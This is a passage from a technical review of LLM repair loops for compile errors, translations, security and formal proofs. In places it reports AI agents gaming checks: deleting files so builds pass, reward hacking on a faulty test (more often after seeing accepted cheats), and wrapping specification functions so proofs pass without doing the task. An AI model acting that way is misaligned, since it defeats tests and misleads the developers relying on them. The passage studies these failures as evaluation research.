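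The best model, Code Llama, had repaired 49 percent of the errors after one round, 58 percent after two and 63 percent after three. Rounds four and five repaired no more. The first three rounds fixed 49, 18 and 12 percent of the errors remaining at the start of each round, a decline similar to that on short Python problems. The prompt mattered as much as the number of rounds. In a single round, Code Llama fixed 19 percent of the errors when given only the source file, 28 percent with only the error log, and 47 percent with the log and the faulty lines.

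Two experienced developers judged 100 of the passing fixes and found 83 percent of them reasonable. If the sample is typical, about 52 percent of the original errors got a reasonable fix, and another 11 percent got an unreasonable fix that still passed the build.

A follow-up on open-source projects, *PhantomRun* (Fu, Ermedahl and colleagues, 2026), had a lower success rate. It reproduced 4,248 compile failures in four embedded systems and repaired at most 45 percent of them, with up to five attempts each. The projects, tools and errors all differed from Ericsson's, so the lower rate can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Models sometimes got a build to pass by deleting files, so the researchers counted the deletion of a whole file as zero changed lines to keep large deletions from distorting the statistics.

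*Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025) describes Google's migration of its software from x86 to Arm processors, in which an orchestrating agent calls a build fixer when code doesn't compile and a test fixer when a test fails. The researchers undid 245 earlier human fixes, and the system repaired the code in 30 percent of cases. They treat this result as a rough indication, partly because an incorrect fix can pass the tests. They did not compare the two fixers with one agent doing both jobs.

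### From a passing fix to one that developers use

FlowAgent, a newer Google system, has the most detailed record of what happens after a repair succeeds. It handles test failures and skips changes that don't build, so its record is evidence about repair loops in general, not about compiler errors. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) counts the code changes that reached each stage.

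| Stage | Code changes | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tests failed | 2,567,829 | |
| The agent tried a repair | 781,874 | 30% |
| It found a fix | 421,818 | 54% |
| The system showed the fix to the developer | 295,508 | 70% |
| The developer previewed it | 65,069 | 22% |
| The developer applied it | 28,554 | 44% |

The agent uses a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google fine-tuned on its own code. It can make up to 100 tool calls in 30 minutes, and a separate step confirms that the tests passed. A successful repair took a median of about 10 minutes, but 30 percent of the fixes came too late because the developer had already edited or submitted the change.

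Developers applied about one in ten of the fixes they could see. The system used 643 billion tokens in total, or roughly 22 million for each change where a developer applied a fix. In a separate review of 195 failures, experts judged 67 percent of the fixes correct, so low quality can't be the only reason developers ignored so many.

Meta's figures are higher than Google's. In *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), an agent built on a Llama model solved 42.3 percent of 123 past test failures, with an average of 11.8 iterations. Over three months in production, developers reviewed 80 percent of the agent's fixes, and 25.5 percent of all its fixes entered the codebase. Google's agent posted its suggestions automatically beside a failing test, and developers previewed only 22 percent of them. The gap between the companies could be due to either the presentation of the fixes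 or their quality.

*Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares two migrations that differed in how much the pipeline could check. The first moved C++ projects to CMake, a standard build system. The model extracted the contents of the old build file as structured data, and templates generated the new file. The pipeline built each project and ran its unit tests before opening a pull request for the owning team to review. The second migration moved Python packages to a new packaging format. The model wrote those changes itself, and the pipeline could check the packaging but not whether the application would run in production. In both migrations, when a check failed, the pipeline sent the errors back to the model, up to three times.

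| Outcome after at least two months | C++ build files | Python packages |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the checks, since a reviewer has less to verify when the project has already been compiled and tested. They also list other possible reasons. The C++ projects resembled one another, so a fix for one carried over to many. The C++ campaign had also started earlier, and an engineer supported its reviews part-time. Two campaigns are too few to show how much each factor contributed. They don't report how many failing changes the repair calls fixed.

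Merge rates can also understate the value of a repair. Of 51 Python repositories whose owners rejected the pull request, 34 later made the migration themselves, and 14 of those reused most of the generated changes. In another migration, at Google, a model generated 74 percent of the submitted changes, and developers estimated that the system halved the time needed, according to *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (2025). Both companies' time savings are estimates by people involved in the work, and neither company timed a comparable manual migration.

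An older Google experiment avoided most of these problems by using random assignment. *Safely repairing broken builds with ML* (Johnston and Tang, 2024) describes a model trained on the company's history of broken and repaired builds. When a build failed, the model suggested a fix in the developer's editor. Google gave the feature to a random half of its developers for 11 weeks. Compared with the other half, they submitted about 2 percent more code changes per week and spent about 2 percent less active coding time on each. The gains are small, but the random assignment is good evidence that the suggestions caused them. The feature offered one fix for a person to accept or reject, so the trial doesn't measure a repair loop that runs by itself.

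Johnston and Tang also found no detectable difference in rollbacks or memory errors between changes made with the suggested fixes and changes made without them. The comparison was not randomised. Developers chose which fixes to accept, and may have accepted them mostly for simple errors.

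## What is wrong with code that compiles: audits, tests and proofs

Ericsson's repair loop accepted any patch that made the build pass, and experienced developers found 17 of 100 such patches unreasonable. A compiler checks that a program follows the rules of its language, but it can't check that the program does what it is meant to do. A model can therefore clear an error by removing the feature that caused it, and a loop that checks only compilation will count that as a success.

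### Four repairs that compile

The Rust function from the earlier example should strip a four-character header from a message and report whether it was "HIGH", but rustc rejects it because `tag` still refers to the deleted text:

```rust
fn is_urgent(msg: &mut String) -> bool {
    let tag = &msg[..4];
    msg.drain(..4);
    tag.starts_with("HIGH")
}
```

Each of the following changes would clear the error. The table gives the effect on the message "HIGHdisk full".

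| Change | Returned value | Message afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the header before deleting it | true | disk full |
| Remove the `drain` line | true | HIGHdisk full |
| Use a raw pointer in an `unsafe` block | false | disk full |
| Replace the body with `false` | false | HIGHdisk full |

Only the version that makes a copy is correct. Removing the `drain` line drops the feature that caused the error. The `unsafe` version weakens a safety check, because the compiler doesn't track raw pointers. Reading through the pointer would typically return whatever text has moved into the header's place, here "disk". The last version does nothing, like the 110 Rust mutators that Mut4All discarded because they changed no test program.

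A test that checks only the returned value would reject the last two versions but pass the one without the `drain` line. To catch that fault, the test must also check the message.

### Compiling and working, measured on the same programs

Compile errors can hide other faults, because a program that doesn't compile never runs. In *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), which tests models on translating programs between languages, Mistral's code model Codestral repaired many Go compile errors about unused imports and variables. Some of the repaired programs then turned out to have logic errors. The compile rate can therefore rise much faster than the share of working programs.

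In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) measured both rates after each repair round. Their system translates C into Rust, compiles the translation and checks it with a tool that flags suspicious code. It then runs the C and the Rust on many random inputs for a fixed time and compares the results. After any failure, it sends the model the errors or the input that exposed the difference. They ran GPT-4o mini 20 times on each of 50 C files, 30 of which were unpublished automotive code that the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

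| Model calls per run, at most | Compiles | Also behaves like the C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repair) | 88% | 69% | 19 points |
| 2 | 98% | 78% | 20 points |
| 3 | 98% | 78% | 20 points |
| 4 | 100% | 78% | 22 points |
| 5 | 100% | 79% | 21 points |

Each figure is the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds, so the rates for a single run are lower. Repair raised both rates by about the same amount, so the gap between them stayed about the same. The loop also returned the inputs on which the programs differed, so the compiler's messages alone don't explain the ten-point gain in working code. A loop that returned only compiler errors would probably have left a larger gap.

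Part of the gap, possibly up to four percentage points, comes from the test setup. For two of the 50 files, the comparison with the C program almost always failed for technical reasons. Longer files also failed more often. Files of up to 500 tokens nearly always succeeded, but most files of more than 1,000 tokens failed.

Other C-to-Rust systems report very different gaps between how much code compiles and how much works. *AdaTrans* compiled about 99 percent of its programs and solved 81 percent. The gap was much smaller in *EvoC2Rust* (2025), where, with DeepSeek-V3, 92.3 percent of the modules in one benchmark compiled and 89.5 percent passed their tests. In another benchmark the figures were 100 and 99.1 percent. *EvoC2Rust* concludes that modules which compile generally work. A small gap can also mean that the tests are lenient, and the two rates alone don't show which explanation is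 right.

Compile rates also depend on how many attempts they cover. In the AdaTrans experiments, the model's estimated compile rate without repair was 99 percent when a task needed only one compiling draft out of 100. If the drafts were independent, a model with a 4.5 percent chance of compiling on each draft would reach the same rate.

### Re-testing translations that had passed

In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) tested the checks used on such translations. Of 34 LLM-based C-to-Rust systems, 11 had released both the original C and their own Rust in runnable form. Hassnain ran each pair on generated inputs and compared every output. A difference counted only if the C program's behaviour on that input was well defined, because C does not define the result of some faulty operations.

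All eleven systems had released defective translations, 126 in total. These contained 160 separate defects, 93 of which caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Most of the others appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. Of the 126 translations, 86 had passed the systems' own checks.

| System | Its own check | Translations re-tested | Defective | Defective but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
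| VERT | Fuzzing and a model checker | 305 | 48 | 48 |
| FLOURINE | Fuzzing against the C | 286 | 6 | 0 |
| ACTOR | Hidden tests | 149 | 36 | 26 |
| AdaTrans | Example tests, then fuzzing | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| RustMap | Functional tests | 94 | 14 | 1 |
| SACTOR | End-to-end tests | 34 | 5 | 5 |
| His2Trans | Project tests | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C2SaferRust | End-to-end tests | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The other three systems each had one defective translation with no recorded verdict. FLOURINE's check had worked, but its developers released the wrong files, including six that the check had rejected.

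For 81 of the 86 defective translations that were accepted, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. One VERT function should compute n(2n − 1), but the Rust translation sums odd numbers and returns n². For n = 3, the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9. VERT also used Kani, a tool that examines every value in a given range, here only 0 and 1. A set-up fault kept the run from reaching the comparison, and the same was true of the other 20 defective functions that had passed Kani. Even a working comparison would have missed this defect, because n² and n(2n − 1) are equal at 0 and 1.

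Some checks ran the right input but ignored most of the result. One SACTOR test printed a failure message but exited with the success code, and the system read only the exit code. C2SaferRust's version of `head`, a tool that prints the start of a file, lost 4,095 bytes of the file in its own acceptance test. The test sent the output to a device file without examining it.

Hassnain's defect count is probably too low, because the new tests can miss bugs. When Hassnain planted small bugs in translations that had agreed with the C code, the tests caught 91 percent of those in PtrTrans's code but only 20 percent of those in C2SaferRust's. An LLM assistant grouped the differences into defects. Hassnain then labelled 12 cases without seeing the assistant's labels, and the two agreed on the cause of all nine defects in that sample.

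The defects also vary in severity. Fourteen of the 26 defective translations that ACTOR accepted differ from the original C only in how they read numbers, for example by rejecting a number with a space in front of it. Many users would not care, but a program that replaces an existing tool has to accept the same input files.

### Tests from the same model

A test can catch a fault in code that compiles, provided the test's expected result is correct. If one model writes both the code and the tests, as GPT-4 did in MetaMut, it can make the same mistake in both.

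A made-up example shows how much it could matter if a model's tests repeat its own misreading of the description. Suppose a model writes 100 programs and 30 are wrong. Independent tests that pass every correct program and catch 80 percent of the wrong ones would accept 76 programs, of which 6 (8 percent) are wrong. Now suppose that half of the 30 faults come from misreading the description and that the tests contain the same misreading. Those 15 programs all pass, along with 3 of the other 15 wrong ones. The pass rate rises from 76 to 88 percent, and the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises to 20 percent. A higher pass rate on a model's own tests can therefore mean that more of the accepted programs are wrong.

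Tests can also leave out a function. For one C library, His2Trans ran 14 tests of its own instead of the project's. None of them called `buffer_append_n`, which should add the first n characters of a string to a buffer. The translation ignores n, so a request to add one character of "hello" adds all five. The project's test for that function fails on the translated code.

A wrong test can create a fault, because the repair loop keeps changing the code until it gives the expected answer. For 7 of the 100 AdaTrans problems that Hassnain re-tested, the original C program doesn't produce the expected outputs that the loop used. Three of the nine defective translations match those expected outputs instead of the C program's. The C program may be at fault in some of these cases, but the translator was still supposed to preserve its behaviour.

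When an original program exists, it is the best source of expected answers for tests. For new code, people or a different model can write tests from the description without seeing the code, and the workflow can keep some of those tests out of the repair loop. Of the 25 C-to-Rust systems whose repair loop runs the code on inputs, only six reported results on inputs that the loop had never used.

Planting bugs, as Hassnain did, easily shows whether a set of tests can detect errors. Heimdall was the only one of the 34 systems whose developers had tried its check on translations they knew to be wrong.

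### Security over repeated revisions

Most tests confirm that a program handles valid input correctly. Security often depends on code that rejects invalid input, such as a check that an index is within an array's bounds. If a model deletes that check, the program can still pass every test.

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs in which analysis tools and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction, producing 400 revised programs. After each round, the researchers looked for vulnerabilities by hand and with static analysers, which examine code without running it.

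The average number of vulnerabilities per program was 2.1 in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. Critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6 percent after five rounds. The starting programs had none, so that increase must be measured from a later round.

| Instruction | Vulnerabilities | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make the code faster | 124 | 37 |
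| "Please improve this code to make it better" | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

In one chain, GPT-4o removed a bounds check in the first round to make a memory function faster, and by the seventh it had written a memory manager that used memory after releasing it. More complex code also had more vulnerabilities, which may explain why requests for new features had such bad results.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about compiler feedback. None of the instructions was to fix a compile error, and most were for changes that carry some risk. The 400 programs also come from only ten starting points, so they are far from independent.

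*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in a larger experiment. It ran 96 chains of ten revisions with GPT-4o, and 43.7 percent of the chains ended with more vulnerabilities than the starting code. With explicit instructions to strengthen security, the share was still 28.6 percent. Two other models showed the same problem.

The researchers then added an automatic check that rejected any revision in which a static analyser found a new vulnerability. Hidden degradation, in which the model removed or weakened a defence without triggering the analyser, occurred in 12.5 percent of the chains without the check and 20.8 percent of those with it. If each group had 96 chains, that is 12 against 20, a difference that could be due to chance. But the check clearly didn't solve the problem. A static analyser looks for known bad patterns, and deleting a validation function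 may not create one.

Their own system first lists the parts of the code that protect it, such as functions that validate input or check permissions. It then accepts a revision only if the tests pass, the analyser finds nothing new, the change is small and every listed part is still present. Hidden degradation fell to 2.1 percent, a drop too large to be chance, though the exact rates depend on the judgement of an LLM reviewer. The same rule would suit a compiler loop, because it rejects a repair that clears an error by deleting a safety check.

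*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), by contrast, reports that feedback on security problems helped. Five code models used this feedback to revise their own programs three times. The average share of secure outputs rose from 70.7 to 79.4 percent, with most of the gain in the first round. Some repairs introduced new flaws, but the models fixed more flaws than they added.

The results are compatible, since models repaired many flaws when given specific reports but gradually damaged safe code when asked for general improvements. However, an automatic detector produced the Reflexion scores, and it could miss the kind of deleted defences that Chen and colleagues found, so it's uncertain how much of the 8.7-point gain a manual review would confirm.

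### Passing a check without doing the task

The faults described so far could all be accidental. An agent can also exploit a flaw in the check to get a passing result, which researchers call reward hacking. A pass in a repair loop may therefore have nothing to do with the quality of the code.

Cheating rates differ widely between current models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates were 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the tracker, adds 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude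 Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The scenarios behind these rates cover 11 environments, and cheating includes crossing a boundary the agent should respect, such as deleting another team's files to free up space (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The rates therefore don't measure cheating on a compiler check. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them but makes the rates hard for others to check. The rates still vary widely, which is a good reason to measure cheating again whenever a workflow changes its model.

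The wording of the task can matter as much as the choice of model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

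Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents working without it. Many repair loops apply a similar rule by stopping as soon as the check passes.

Agents were also more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat in the record. Of those that saw one marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record. TraceCoder gives its agents a record of failed repairs, which helped in its ablation. Vaid's result suggests that such a record should leave out code that tried to bypass the check.

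The models differed again. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every problem in these experiments contained a test that code could pass only by cheating, so the rates would be lower in a workflow with sound checks. The rates are most relevant to loops with wrong tests, like those in the AdaTrans problems.

### Proof checkers as feedback

A test covers only the inputs it runs, while a proof can cover every input, and languages such as Lean and Dafny let a computer check the proof. The programmer or model writes a specification of what must be true of the input and the output, and the checker accepts the program only with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

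Programs with loops usually need an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and after every pass through it. This simplified program computes the n(2n − 1) that VERT's translation got wrong:

```
ensures result = n * (2*n - 1)

result := 0
i := 0
while i < n
  invariant i <= n
  invariant result = i * (2*i - 1)
  i := i + 1
  result := result + 4*i - 3
```

The checker needs proofs of three statements. The first is that the invariants hold at the start, where both sides are 0. The second is that each pass of the loop preserves them, which is true because i(2i − 1) + 4(i + 1) − 3 equals (i + 1)(2(i + 1) − 1). The third is that the specification holds when the loop ends, which is true because i then equals n, and substituting n for i turns the invariant into the specification.

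VERT's translation adds 2i − 1 in each pass, so the result goes from 1 to 4 when i goes from 1 to 2, but the invariant requires 6. The proof that each pass preserves the invariant fails, so the checker rejects the program without running it on any input.

Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, built agents that write such programs and their proofs together in Lean. In the simpler version, one agent writes everything, receives Lean's error messages and tries again. The other version divides the work:

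1. An agent writes the program and its invariants, and the framework turns them into separate statements to prove, called subgoals.
2. An automatic solver proves the subgoals that it can.
3. Each remaining subgoal goes to its own prover agent. These agents work in parallel, and each one revises its proof using Lean's errors.
4. A prover agent that judges its subgoal impossible asks for a change to the program or an invariant.
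5. An implementing agent makes the change. The system matches old and new subgoals by name and reuses the proofs that still apply.
6. Once every subgoal has a proof, the system assembles the full proof and Lean checks it.

A failed subgoal gives more specific feedback than a failed test. If the proof is missing a fact, the invariant is probably too weak. If the statement to be proved is false, the program is wrong or the invariant is too strong. Automatic solvers alone give little of this feedback, because they often fail without a usable reason.

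The researchers tested both versions on Verina and Clever-Loom, two sets of small programming tasks with formal specifications. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Verina, one agent | Verina, subgoals | Clever-Loom, one agent | Clever-Loom, subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
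| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

The single agent had up to 16 separate attempts of 32 turns each, or 512 turns in total. The subgoal version had up to 128 agents with 8 turns each, or 1,024 turns. Even with twice as many turns allowed, dividing the work gave worse results for three of the four models and only a small gain for Gemini 3 Pro. The models date from late 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably solve more tasks.

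Subgoals may be more useful for longer programs. A person divided Heapsort, an in-place sorting algorithm, into three routines and wrote a specification for each. The system, using Claude Opus 4.5, then wrote and verified the program with 357 subagents. The same approach left one of three routines unproved for both Quicksort and Mergesort. The programs run in Lean, which manages memory automatically, so the method doesn't yet extend to C++ or Rust.

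### What a proof leaves open

Once Lean accepts a complete proof, the program meets its specification for every permitted input, but the specification may still be wrong or incomplete. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is trivial. The specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

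WybeCoder's agents exploited a gap of this kind. Some specifications in Verina include a function that computes the answer, and the agents could submit a program that just wrapped that function. In a task to count the numbers below a threshold, the model copied the counting expression from the specification into its program. The proofs were valid, but the researchers wanted programs that used loops and arrays, which the specifications didn't require.

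Gloeckle and colleagues added an LLM judge that rejected such wrappers. In a GPT-5 run with subgoals, the success rate fell from 75.1 to 51.9 percent. Nearly a third of the apparent successes had met the formal specification without doing the intended task. All the scores in the table come from runs with the judge, so they depend on its decisions as well as on Lean's checks.

Specifications can also be impossible to satisfy. Agents proved this for 12 of Verina's 189 tasks, and the Verina scores count these disproofs as solved. The best score of 74.1 percent therefore means 140 tasks solved, of which about 128 were working programs. An ordinary repair loop would have used its whole budget on each of the 12, which is a good reason to let an agent challenge the specification.

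The proof must also be checked for the word `sorry`, which Lean accepts in place of a missing proof with only a warning. A loop that checks only for errors would accept a program whose hardest step has no proof, much as a compile-only loop accepts a function with its difficult line deleted.

Reviewing a specification is usually easier than reviewing the program, because the specification is often shorter and doesn't describe how the program works. A reviewer can test the specification by writing a few obviously wrong programs, such as one that returns an empty list, and confirming that the specification rules them out. The reviewer also has to confirm that the specification allows at least one output for every permitted input. In WybeCoder, people write the specifications.
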